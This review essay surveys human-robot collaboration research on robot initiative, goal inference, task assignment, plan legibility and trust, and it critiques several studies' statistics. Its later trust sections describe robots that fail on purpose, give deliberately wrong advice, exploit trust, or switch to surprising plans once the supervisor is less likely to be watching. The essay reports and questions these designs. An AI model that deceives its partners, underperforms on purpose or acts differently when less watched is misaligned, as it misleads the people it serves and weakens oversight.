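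Unprompted help was not clearly faster than help after a delay, even though the robot did about twice as many steps. Baraglia and colleagues point out that people moved objects far faster than the robot did. In the delay mode, the person did nearly three quarters of the steps. In the unprompted mode, the person and the robot worked at the same time more often, at least on the four-object tray, but the slower robot did about half the steps.

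The times also reflect an artificial pace. After each step, the person had to record on a tablet who had moved what and where. The researchers added this task to space out her actions so that the robot could follow them. It also gave her something useful to do while the robot moved, whereas a cook waiting for eggs might have nothing to do.

Schulz, Kratzer and Toussaint (2018), in *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks*, found a different order of speed when they tried similar modes with ten people and a PR2. Building a small bridge from blocks took 60 seconds with the most anticipatory version of the robot, 83 when people had to ask for help, and 118 when the robot waited for a delay before helping. Help after a delay was the slowest mode here, but on Baraglia and colleagues' six-object tray it was faster than help on request. This may be because Schulz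 and colleagues divided the blocks between the two sides of the table, so the pair probably had to wait for the robot several times, whereas the trays required the robot's help with only one object. Unprompted help was the fastest or close to it in both experiments.

### Why people preferred control to a hesitant robot

People rated the interaction about equally good when the robot helped unprompted and when it helped on request, but significantly worse when it helped after a delay. These ratings tracked how much the robot did rather than how fast the pair finished. When people could decide, they gave the robot about half of the steps, and it did about the same share unprompted.

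In the delay mode, a person could get help only by slowing down. One participant did this to give the robot time to join in. Others called the robot "lazy" or "hesitant". They didn't rate it lower for perceiving their actions or keeping track of the task, so they seem to have thought that it knew what to do and wasn't doing it. In the mode where people could ask for help, asking took time but reliably produced it.

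In a separate question, 12 of the 18 said they would let the robot take the initiative, and six wanted control. Fourteen had ranked one of the two modes without requests as their favorite, so at least two of them still wanted control in general.

Unprompted help was the favourite of 72 percent of people in this experiment and 67 percent in the brick-building study by Arreghini and colleagues. Arreghini and colleagues later contrasted the two studies, describing most people in the tray experiment as wanting to control when the robot stepped in, but the 2016 figures don't support this. In the brick-building study, the five people who preferred to request their bricks said they wanted more control.

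The preferred mode can change with the task, even for the same person. In a second experiment, Schulz and colleagues had 12 people do four tasks with a robot that acted by itself, a robot that waited for commands, and a robot that also told them what to do. These are the numbers who preferred each:

| | Robot acts by itself | Person commands | Robot commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks by colour | 8 | 1 | 3 |
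| Stack them in a set order | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Build a bridge | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Balance an upside-down bridge | 3 | 7 | 2 |

In the balancing task, the person and the robot had to put down matching blocks at the same moment, or the structure would fall. People who preferred to command the robot said they wanted control over this timing. The robot that acted by itself was still fastest on average in all four tasks, so these people chose control over speed. Bad timing also did more harm here than in sorting, where a block can go down at any moment.

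### When the robot doesn't already know the goal

The tray experiment's main limit is that the robot always had the correct goal. Every step it could take was one the tray needed, so it couldn't lay the tray for the wrong meal, though it could act at a bad moment or do something the person had meant to do herself. In Horvitz's terms, the probability of the goal was 1, so the loss from a wrong guess didn't affect the decision to help. The experiment tests timing and initiative, but not how much people would like unprompted help from a robot that sometimes gets their goal wrong.

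Baraglia and colleagues concluded that robots should ideally always be proactive, but they expected incomplete knowledge and uncertain perception to make this difficult outside the laboratory. For such cases, they suggested that the robot take the initiative but also let people command particular actions.

In Munzer, Mollard and Lopes (2017), *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, ten people assembled a toolbox with a two-armed Baxter robot, which could pick up a part, hand it over, hold it steady for screwing, or move its arms out of the way. In one condition, participants used a tablet to tell the robot every action to take. In the other, the robot learned from their instructions during the first of three assemblies. From the second assembly on, it predicted which action was right in each new situation. It started the action by itself if its confidence was above a threshold,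 and otherwise asked for confirmation.

People gave fewer instructions with each assembly, while the robot did about as much as before. Nine of the ten preferred the robot that learned, and they rated it a better co-worker. They were also more afraid of it, even though it behaved more as they expected. Munzer and colleagues note that both versions sometimes fumbled because their movements were imprecise, and suspect that a more reliable robot would frighten people less. A fumble may well be more alarming when the person didn't start the movement.

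Participants wanted about the same increase in initiative from both robots, although one took none and the other started about half of its actions by itself. People can evidently fear a robot and still want it to take more initiative, so a preference for an anticipatory robot is weak evidence that they trust it. The study shares a gap with the tray experiment. The goal was always the same toolbox, so the robot could be wrong about the next step but not about what the person was building.

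Speaking up may help less when a robot knows less about the task. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with NICO, a child-sized robot that ran on a large language model. NICO could look up facts about objects in the room but didn't know which ones belonged to a puzzle or how to solve it. In one version, it spoke only to pass on scheduled hints or to answer when someone said its name. In the other, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds without interaction.

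The second version led to more than three times as many interactions (98 against 29), but neither ratings of the robot nor the time to solve the puzzles differed significantly. Ten of 14 pairs escaped with the robot that spoke unprompted, compared with 13 of 14 with the other. Vitry and colleagues call this a non-significant trend (p = 0.077), a value that fits a count of 56 individuals. But each pair succeeded or failed together, and counting the 28 pairs instead gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the gap could easily be chance. Talking also differs from moving objects, because two people thinking aloud to each other can't easily ignore a third voice.

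### Who divides up the work

In the tray-setting task, the robot never told the person what to do. She could take any object she was allowed to touch, and the robot worked around her. A robot that assigns her tasks takes over a different kind of decision, because it chooses what she does.

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, compared ways of assigning jobs in a mock factory. Each of 24 people worked with a PR2 and a human assistant to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Fetching and building each kit were separate jobs, 16 in all, and the robot could only fetch. The participant assigned all the jobs, chose only their own, or left all of them to the robot's scheduling program. The robot always decided the order of the jobs.

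| | Person assigns all jobs | Person chooses her own | Robot assigns all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to plan (seconds) | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Time to assemble (seconds) | 582 | 564 | 520 |

People were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work, and least willing when they had to assign it all themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like the middle arrangement best. One participant called comparing the times of three workers "a headache". When people chose jobs, they gave themselves 11 to 12 percent more work than the robot gave them, and they tended to have the robot fetch for them rather than for the assistant.

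Answers to the questionnaire's two items on trust did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, so people were more willing to work under the robot's plan without clearly trusting it more. Some objected to the plan on principle. One wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let them override it. The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes on the task. Gombolay and colleagues caution that factory workers could feel differently, because they do the job every day and a robot might threaten their livelihoods.

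Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 48 people at a Canadian university to arrange 20 coloured blocks with a mobile robot called Fetch. Each person had 45 seconds to memorize a pattern, then worked from a sheet that left some of the colours uncertain. The person and the robot could each choose a block to place or assign one to the other. The robot estimated from the person's choices whether she preferred to lead or follow and adapted, but it took back the lead if she made too many mistakes.

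In interviews afterwards, 17 people said they preferred to lead and 20 preferred to collaborate with a slight lead. Seven leaned towards following, and four fitted none of these groups. Most people therefore wanted to assign the tasks, whereas participants in Gombolay and colleagues' study were happy to give up that role.

The two tasks differed in how hard they were to plan and how much the robot's plan helped. In the mock factory, people needed about five minutes to assign 16 jobs, and their plans were slower than the robot's. With the blocks, they could make one small choice at a time, and they carried out those choices faster than Fetch did. Several people said they kept more blocks for themselves because the robot was slow. On the pattern that most people found hardest to remember, they chose fewer blocks themselves and let the robot assign more. People seem to give up decisions that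 are tiring or that they expect to get wrong, and keep the easy ones.

This also fits the tray experiment, where choosing the next object took little thought and the unprompted robot left that choice to the person. A person who wants to lead can decide what she will do next and still be glad that the robot fetches its own objects without being asked. In *Learning Semantics of Gestural Instructions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot learned to predict a person's next hand signal, which reduced the number of signals she had to give. Most participants favoured it, but a few were uncomfortable with a robot that made its own decisions.

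People trusted Fetch more after working with it than after only watching a video of it, and more after the third task than after the first. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues credit the robot's adaptive planning, but nobody worked with a version that didn't adapt, so familiarity could explain the rise just as well. The robot also had the correct pattern and could fix people's mistakes. As in the tray-setting study, people never had to deal with a robot that acted confidently on the wrong goal.

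### People who don't ask

A robot that waits for a request does nothing the person hasn't agreed to, but this works only if people ask when they need help. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, gave 20 people a 32-piece puzzle to assemble with a robot arm that passed them pieces on command. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box and showed the instructions in greyscale on a tablet, so that everyone would get stuck. Saying "need help" connected participants to a human assistant outside the room who couldn't see them.

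People waited an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it. Four waited more than three minutes, and two never asked. Two people failed to finish the puzzle, and another two noticed that the hidden piece was missing but finished without asking about it. In interviews, 13 people said they worried about bothering the assistant, and seven said they worried about being judged.

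People showed no such reluctance with the trays. When the robot waited for requests, they had it do about half the steps. In the brick study, 88 percent of participants asked the robot to fetch bricks at least five times. Perhaps this is because asking a robot to fetch something is ordinary delegation, while telling another person that you are stuck feels like admitting failure. Most of San Martin and colleagues' participants expected asking a robot to be easier, and some thought they would ask sooner and more often. None had tried it, because the arm in the experiment only delivered pieces.

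Their views on unrequested help were similarly hypothetical. Eleven liked the idea of a robot that helped without being asked, and eleven liked the idea of asking it for help. Nine worried that help might come too soon, and seven preferred a hint to a complete solution. Five suggested that the robot point to the missing piece instead of bringing it, leaving the person to finish the step.

A robot that helps after a delay might do better with the puzzle than it did with the trays. Laying a tray was easy, so the robot was waiting for difficulties that seldom arose, and people saw it as holding back. On the puzzle, 17 of the 20 people got stuck on a step for about a minute, and nine for more than two minutes. Recognising those pauses would be the hard part. San Martin and colleagues found them by having two people label the videos afterwards, but a robot would have to tell someone who is stuck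 from someone who is only thinking.

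## A rescue robot that infers the goal instead of being told

The robots that laid trays and passed puzzle pieces were told from the start what the person was making. When someone searches a damaged building, her goal changes with what she finds, and she may be too busy to report it. In *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot is a better partner if it can infer the person's current goal.

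The study simulated an office building after a disaster such as a fire. Each of 16 students steered a robot called X and saw the building only through its cameras. A second robot, Mary, moved around the same building autonomously. Two casualties, one critically and one lightly injured, were in the building, and nobody told the student or Mary which rooms the casualties were in. The team had to find both, carry them to medical rooms, bring a medical kit for each and treat them. Each robot could carry one casualty or one kit at a time. Only X could give treatment, which required the student to solve a few puzzles within two minutes.

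Mary chose its own goals in both versions of the experiment. It picked the job that would help the team most, given what the operator was doing, and displayed that job on the operator's screen. The operator could stop Mary and take over the job. In one version, Mary received the operator's goal only if the operator pressed a key and picked it from a list. In the other, Mary also inferred the goal when the operator didn't report one.

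Both versions of the robot act without waiting for a command, so the results show only what goal inference adds. They don't show how either version compares with a reactive robot.

### Comparing two plans

Mary's inference uses a method that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2010. For each goal the operator might have, a planning program works out two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the moves Mary has observed, and the other is the cheapest plan that does not. Let Δ be the cost of the plan without the moves minus the cost of the plan with them. If the moves lie on the best route to a goal, avoiding them means a detour, so Δ is positive. If they lead away from the goal, Δ is negative. The likelihood of the moves, given that goal, is then

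1 / (1 + e^(−β × Δ))

where β sets how much a difference in cost matters. Mary starts with no preference among the goals, so it only has to rescale the likelihoods to add up to 1.

This example uses invented costs and a β of 1. Mary has seen X go down the hallway towards the medical rooms.

| Possible goal | Cost with the moves | Cost without them | Δ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
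| Take the critical casualty to the top medical room | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Search another room | 11 | 10 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Fetch a medical kit | 14 | 10 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

CLIPS, described earlier, weighs a person's words and moves together. Mary treats a report from the operator as fact and uses the operator's moves only when there is no report.

The formula limits how sure Mary can become. When the moves don't change the cost of reaching a goal, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, a goal that fits the moves perfectly is at most twice as probable as a goal whose cost they don't change. If the right goal fits perfectly and the moves don't change the cost of three others, its probability can't exceed 0.4, however clearly the operator is heading for it.

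### From a camera to a medical kit

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the operator has found the critical casualty and is taking him to the top medical room. She hasn't reported this, and Mary is still searching other rooms. Two security cameras send Mary pictures of X as it moves along two stretches of hallway, and Mary uses them to recalculate the probability of each goal. If the highest probability is above a preset threshold, Mary assumes that goal is the operator's.

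Mary now knows that someone has found the critical casualty, so it removes the job of carrying him from its own list. It also reprioritizes the remaining jobs. The casualty needs immediate treatment, which requires a kit, so fetching one now comes before searching for the other casualty. Mary displays its new goal and makes a fourteen-step plan. It opens the door to the storage area, picks up a kit, carries it along the hallway, opens the door to the medical area and puts the kit down in the room the operator is heading for.

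If the operator had found the lightly injured casualty first, Mary would have kept searching because the critically injured one was still missing. The version without inference would have kept searching in either case until the operator remembered to press the key.

A needless trip with a kit does little harm, but a wrong inference could do more if it makes Mary drop a job from its list. Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator might drive X to a medical room empty-handed, or deliver kits before finding anyone, and that either could cause Mary to infer the wrong goal. If Mary wrongly infers that the operator is carrying a casualty, it leaves him for her to rescue, even though she isn't coming for him. The screen showed the operator what Mary was doing, but not what Mary had inferred about her own actions, so she could easily have missed such a mistake.

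### Results for 16 people

Students were assigned alternately to the two versions, so eight worked with each, and every student did the task once. Teams with the inferring Mary completed the whole task sooner but did not treat the critical casualty significantly sooner. Operators reported their goals to the inferring Mary much less often and liked it more than the other version.

Zhang and colleagues compared the groups with F-tests, in which a larger F means that chance is a less likely explanation for the difference. For 16 people in two groups (1 and 14 degrees of freedom), F has to exceed about 4.60 for p to be below 0.05, 8.86 for p below 0.01, and 17.14 for p below 0.001. Several of the published p-values don't match their F:

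| Measure | F | Published p | p that follows from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for Mary | 23.26 | < 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Operator's reports of her goal | 18.27 | < 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| How much Mary could be better | 17.80 | < 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| How realistic the task and Mary felt | 11.63 | < 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Comfort and satisfaction | 11.29 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Time for the whole task | 8.34 | < 0.01 | 0.012 |
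| Mary's changes of goal | 7.58 | < 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Effectiveness of the team, as rated | 6.57 | < 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 4.64 | < 0.01 | 0.049 |
| Trust | 3.78 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Awareness of the situation, as rated | 2.78 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The p-values for all nine differences that Zhang and colleagues called significant stay below 0.05, although the one for the puzzles only just does. But they made 15 comparisons, and that many unrelated comparisons would produce at least one p below 0.05 by chance more than half the time. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 15 and so requires a p below 0.0033, which only the first three rows of the table meet. The evidence that people liked the inferring Mary and told it less is therefore strong for such a small study. The evidence that it saved time is reasonable, but it needs a repeat with more people.

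The effect on trust is harder to judge. With eight people in each group, an F of 3.78 corresponds to a gap of almost one standard deviation, which would be large if it were real. But a study this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so the result is compatible with a substantial rise in trust or with none. Participants also gave these ratings after a single session, and trust can change as people keep working with a robot.

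Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the critical casualty didn't get treatment sooner. People are good at putting the most urgent job first, so they may have needed less help with it. They may also have been reluctant to entrust it to Mary. The operators' choices don't clearly support the second reason, because they stopped the version of Mary that inferred the goal slightly less often than the other version, and the difference wasn't significant. Luck could also have hidden a difference in treatment time, which depended on which room the team happened to search first.

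Zhang and colleagues call the questions about comfort and satisfaction a measure of "complacency" and treat the higher score as good news. The label is misleading because, in research on automation, complacency usually means that people stop checking a machine they should still check. Someone who feels at ease with Mary may or may not have stopped checking.

### The burden of unexpected help

Zhang and colleagues expected the version of Mary that infers the goal to make the operator's work more demanding. They give the example of a cook who needs eggs for an omelette. The robot guesses what she needs and heads for the fridge, but she decides it is too slow and gets the eggs herself. The pair would have done better if she had heated the pan in the meantime. But noticing what the robot is doing, estimating how long it will take and rearranging her own steps all take attention.

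Operators rated their mental workload slightly higher with the inferring Mary, and Zhang and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis. I don't think it is, because p was 0.404. If the two versions were equally demanding, a gap at least that large would appear in about 40 percent of such studies. Operators also solved the puzzles more accurately with the inferring Mary, which suggests a lower workload. They may have had more attention for the puzzles because they spent less time reporting their goals.

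The experiment also tested the worry only mildly. Mary displayed each new goal, so its help was rarely a complete surprise, and the version that inferred the goal changed it less often than the other version did. Zhang and colleagues expect the burden to grow in more complex tasks where people have to adapt to the robot more often.

### Plans whose first steps reveal the rest

A person has less to work out if she can tell from the robot's first moves what it will do next. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues developed a way to choose such plans. They call a plan *t-predictable* if someone who knows the robot's goal and has seen its first t steps can correctly infer the remaining steps. For example, a cook may know that the robot is going to cut the vegetables. With such a plan, she should be able to infer from its first cut the order in which it will cut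 the rest.

The method applies the CLIPS model of efficient behaviour in reverse, with the robot using it to estimate what a person will expect the robot to do. After the first t steps, the probability that the person expects a particular ending is proportional to e^(−β × its cost). The robot searches for the plan whose own ending has the highest probability.

Suppose the robot has several places to visit and β is 1. After the most efficient first step, the three best ways of finishing have lengths 10, 10.5 and 11. A person would expect the shortest with a probability of only 0.51. After a different first step, the three best ways have lengths 11, 14 and 15, and the probability that the person expects the shortest rises to 0.94. The second plan is longer, but the person can prepare for each stop.

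Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit none, one or two of its five or six targets and then predicted the order of the rest. One robot took the shortest route. Another planned its route so that the remaining order would be clearest after one target, and a third did the same for two targets. People who saw one target predicted best with the robot that had planned for one. Those who saw two did better with the robot that had planned for two than with the one that took the shortest route. Across all the layouts, people's accuracy correlated closely with the model's predictions of it (0.87).

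A clear plan can still irritate people. The robot that planned for two targets often began with detours that made sense only later, and one participant complained that it "starts out in the worst way". People who saw two targets didn't prefer this robot to the one that had planned for one. Fisac and colleagues suggest balancing how clear the plan is after different numbers of steps, including before the first step, when the most efficient plan is the easiest to predict.

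They then had 14 people work with a real wheeled robot that switched off five power sources, marked by circles on the floor. Each person used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot got there. People succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move revealed the rest of its route than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the revealing routes. They also rated the robot 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale when it took those routes, averaged over trust, fluency and three other qualities.

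These people had to predict the robot to do their own part, as the cook does when she decides whether to heat the pan. However, Fisac and colleagues didn't measure workload, so it is still a guess that revealing plans make unexpected help less tiring. The method also assumes that the person knows the robot's goal. A robot that acts on its own inference may pursue a goal the person doesn't have, and she first has to find out what that goal is.

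### Robots that ask before a repair

People can also keep track of a robot if it tells them what it has found and asks before it starts. Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023), in *Improving Human-Robot Team Performance with Proactivity and Shared Mental Models*, tested this with 23 people in a virtual spaceship. Edgar, Aygun and colleagues (2024) gave a longer account in *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*.

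Each person worked with two simulated robots to keep power tubes running in the ship's three wings. A failing tube broke for good unless the team repaired it within 90 seconds. For each repair, the person had to switch the tube off, let a robot fix it, and switch it on again. Meanwhile, she had to keep returning to the centre of the ship to mark rock formations on a map, a second task the researchers added to keep her busy.

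The two robots had a *shared mental model*, a record of the state of the tubes, each robot's goals and what anyone had already said. It kept them from patrolling the same wing or repeating each other's messages. Each participant worked with three versions of the robots, in random order, for seven minutes each. In all three versions, the robots had the shared record and decided for themselves where to patrol. The silent version gave information only when the person asked. The informing version told her about damaged tubes. The asking version also asked whether to repair the worst one, and reminded her if she had forgotten to switch it off.

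| | Silent | Informing | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 183 s | 178 s | 162 s |
| Power at the end | 27% | 33% | 41% |
| Increase in pupil size | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Workload, as rated | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The asking robots, but not the informing ones, did significantly better than the silent ones on the first three measures. Edgar and colleagues offer a practical explanation. After an informing robot announced a damaged tube, the person had to decide what to do, remember which tube it was and give an order, and by then the robot might be on its way to another wing. The asking robot stayed until the person answered, and a yes or no was enough.

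In Horvitz's terms, these robots gained by asking, because they never repaired a tube without the person's agreement. They couldn't have, since only she could switch a tube off. The result is good evidence that well-timed questions to a busy person help, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the robots had acted without asking.

Pupils widen when people think harder, so Edgar and colleagues took the smaller increase in pupil size as a sign that both talking versions reduced mental effort. I give this result less weight than a p-value below 0.0001 would normally deserve, because only 15 people had usable recordings. The reported effect size fits a test on about 900 measurements, 20 from each of three sessions for 15 people. Measurements from the same person in the same session resemble one another, so 900 of them are much weaker evidence than measurements from 900 people. People's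 ratings of their own workload showed no significant difference. Edgar and colleagues suggest the whole task was so stressful that people couldn't tell afterwards which session had been harder.

The robots' initiative didn't detectably burden people in either experiment. Ratings of how well people understood the ship's state were also almost identical for the three versions, though the researchers had feared that people would pay less attention to the ship's state.

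### One robot and three people

Mary and the spaceship robots each had one human partner, but emergency crews usually have several people who also have to coordinate with each other. *Taking Initiative in Human-Robot Action Teams* (Jamshad, Haripriyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which a robot worked with five teams of three people. Each team attempted two 20-minute escape rooms, one about a medical emergency and one about a chemical spill. The robot, Stretch, had wheels and an arm, and a researcher secretly controlled it throughout. In one room it acted only on request, and in the other it also made suggestions and fetched things unasked.

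In *Analysis of Social Signals in Human-Robot Action Teams* (Ramaraj, Haripriyan and colleagues, 2024), one team finished both rooms and the other four finished one each. Five teams are too few to show whether the robot's initiative helped. Even if the four teams that finished one room had all done so with the robot that took the initiative, a result that one-sided in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight.

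The videos better explain why a robot's help may go to waste. Even a correct prediction saves no time if the team has stopped listening to the robot. *Human-Robot Action Teams* (Haripriyan, 2024) describes a team whose members were discussing their next step when the robot directed them to an item they needed and hadn't found. They ignored the suggestion and asked the robot to fetch something else. When the robot offered to help another team after a technical fault, someone told it to "just sit there and look pretty", although that team had laughed off a mistake by one of its own members.

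Stretch's slow movements also took up people's attention. While it was picking up a block, all three members of one team watched it and kept repeating their instructions, when they could have worked on something else. In another team, someone saw the robot adjust its position, thought it was struggling, and began to direct it move by move. Vitry and colleagues' escape-room robot could interrupt people only by talking, but a robot that moves can also distract them when they can't tell what it is doing, even if they asked for its help.

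## A table-clearing robot and how trust grows or is lost

A person who doubts a robot tends to watch it or do its job herself, so its initiative saves her little. Most of the experiments described so far measured trust with a questionnaire after a single session. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) treated trust as something that changes with each action, and built a robot that accounts for those changes when it plans.

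The robot clears a table that holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. It chooses each object without asking. Once its arm starts to move, the person can leave it alone or step in and pick up the object herself. The team scores these points:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

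A sealed bottle survives a fall, but the can spills and the glass breaks. By Horvitz's formula, a person who wants the most points should leave the glass to the robot only if she thinks its chance of success is above 9/12, or 0.75. The threshold is about 0.67 for the can and zero for a bottle.

### Trust as a hidden quantity

The robot can't observe the person's trust, so Chen and colleagues used a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model for choosing a series of actions when the robot can't see part of the situation and has to estimate it from what it does see. Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates the probabilities as the work goes on.

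To do this, it needs to know how events change trust and how trust changes what people do. Chen and colleagues learned both from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. The model of change is a straight line with some random variation:

new trust = α × old trust + β + noise

The values of α and β depend on what has just happened. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or dipped slightly. A failure lowered trust more when trust had been high.

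Trust then affects b, the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with an object. Leaving the object to the robot is worth

v = b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure

and the probability that she does so is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). This gives the following probabilities:

| Her estimate b | Leaves it a bottle | Leaves it the can | Leaves it the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
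| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Her trust makes little difference to what she does about a bottle and a great deal of difference to what she does about the glass. (In the full model, the same level of trust can give a different b for each object.)

This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one with a fixed b, even though it had more parameters. The better test of the model is whether it improves a robot's performance.

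### Bottles first, glass last

A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass, which is worth the most points. Suppose b is 0.7 at the start and 0.9 after the other four objects are cleared. If the robot never fails, the glass earns an average of 3 × 0.35, or about 1.1 points, when the robot clears it first, and 3 × 0.86, or about 2.6, when the robot clears it last. Clearing a bottle first instead of last loses only about 0.04 points. The robot has to clear all five objects anyway, so building trust takes no extra work. The trust-aware robot therefore took the three bottles, then the can, then the glass.

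Chen and colleagues compared the two robots online, where 201 people watched videos, and in a laboratory, where 20 people sat with a real robot arm. Neither robot failed. Online, people stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass when the robot took trust into account. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass. The human-robot team's score was significantly higher in both experiments.

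Each real robot had only ten partners, so the 71 percent must mean that seven people protected the glass from one robot and two from the other. A gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. The total scores and the online results are stronger evidence.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the robot start with the glass gained a lot of trust at once. The trust-aware robot seems to have done better because it attempted the glass after trust had grown.

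### When less trust is better

Chen and colleagues also worked out what the robot should do if it would break the glass nine times out of ten. Letting the robot move the glass is then worth an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8 points, so the person should step in. In this case the robot should reach for the glass first, while her trust is low and she is most likely to stop it.

They then let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan now starts with the can, to test how much she trusts the robot. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that her b is 0.9 or 0.5. If she lets it take the can, the probability that b is 0.9 rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.27), or about 0.75. With a bottle it would rise only to 0.53, and the glass is too risky to use as a test. If she steps in at the can, the robot has no need to lower her trust. Otherwise,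 it fails with the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass.

Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worth doing if it makes her about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9/7.8 ≈ 0.12). If each bottle were worth a full point, failing would have to make her 38 percentage points more likely to save it.

In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, while a plan that aimed for the highest trust averaged −1.65. Chen and colleagues didn't test the deliberate failures on real people, who might feel differently about the robot if they found out it was failing on purpose.

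The arm in these experiments couldn't speak, but a robot that can talk has the simpler option of saying that it will probably drop the glass. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that a team needs enough trust for the task, and that more is not always better. If a robot is poorly suited to a task, they suggest either reducing people's trust in it or giving a person more control so that the task requires less trust.

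### Reliance the robot hasn't earned

The trust-aware robot moved the sealed bottles first so that people would stop protecting the wine glass, although lifting a bottle is weak evidence that a robot can lift a glass. This robot could handle glasses, but moving the bottles first might have reassured people just as well if it couldn't.

People generalise their trust in a robot from one task to another. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a robot do household tasks and then rate their trust in it for other tasks. On a seven-point scale, their trust for a task of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, differed by 0.28 points from their trust for the task they had watched. For a different kind of task, such as crossing a room, the difference was 1.78 points. After seeing the robot succeed, people extended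 their trust more readily to tasks they considered easy.

A robot using the trust-POMDP encourages reliance only when it expects reliance to score more points. When it expects to break the glass, the same calculation leads it to make her step in. But this protects her only if the robot is right about its own ability. Suppose it is certain that it can lift the glass, but in fact succeeds six times in ten. Leaving it the glass is then worth −1.8 points on average. Moving the bottles first builds her trust, which makes her less likely to step in and correct the robot's mistake. In the earlier example, it raises the probability that she leaves the robot the glass from 0.35 to 0.86, and so raises the expected loss from 0.6 to 1.5 points.

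*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot whose supervisor checks on it less as her trust grows. While her trust is low, the robot follows plans she would expect, or explains itself, even if this takes more effort. When her trust is high, it switches to plans that take less effort but might surprise her, because she is less likely to be watching or to stop it. This is efficient if the robot understands the task correctly, which the researchers assume.

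Another danger is that the robot's objective differs from the person's. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, point out that people tend to assume a robot acts rationally towards its goal, and that a robot that accounts for this assumption can exploit it. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, address such a conflict in driving. An autonomous car repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver, who may stop giving way if she learns that the car always gives way. Earlier systems drove unpredictably so that she couldn't predict what the car would do. The new one still aims to make her yield, but it balances its influence over her against her trust. People trusted it significantly more, and it merged about as well.

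Misleading a person may help a robot achieve a goal they share. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises its human partner whether to wear heavy protective gear. They assumed that a person with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot that planned only for the mission sometimes gave her wrong advice so that she would make the right choice.

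Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, and this reward shrank as the mission went on. In their model only correct advice raises trust, so the extra reward favours honesty. The same reward would not solve the problem at the table, where the robot can gain trust by moving a bottle. The robot could earn trust with the glass more fairly by telling the person how often it has dropped one.

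### Why trust can be slow to return

In Guo and colleagues' model, one failure can also outweigh several successes. Average trust is s/(s + f), where s is the total for good experiences and f is the total for bad ones. Suppose both totals start at 1, each success adds 1 to s, and each failure adds 2 to f. After four successes, trust is 5/6, or 0.83. One failure lowers it to 5/8, or 0.63, and the robot then needs ten more successes to get back to 0.83.

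A long record makes trust more stable. After forty successes, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.93. In the table-clearing model, by contrast, the effect of a failure depends on the current level of trust, regardless of how many successes led to that level.

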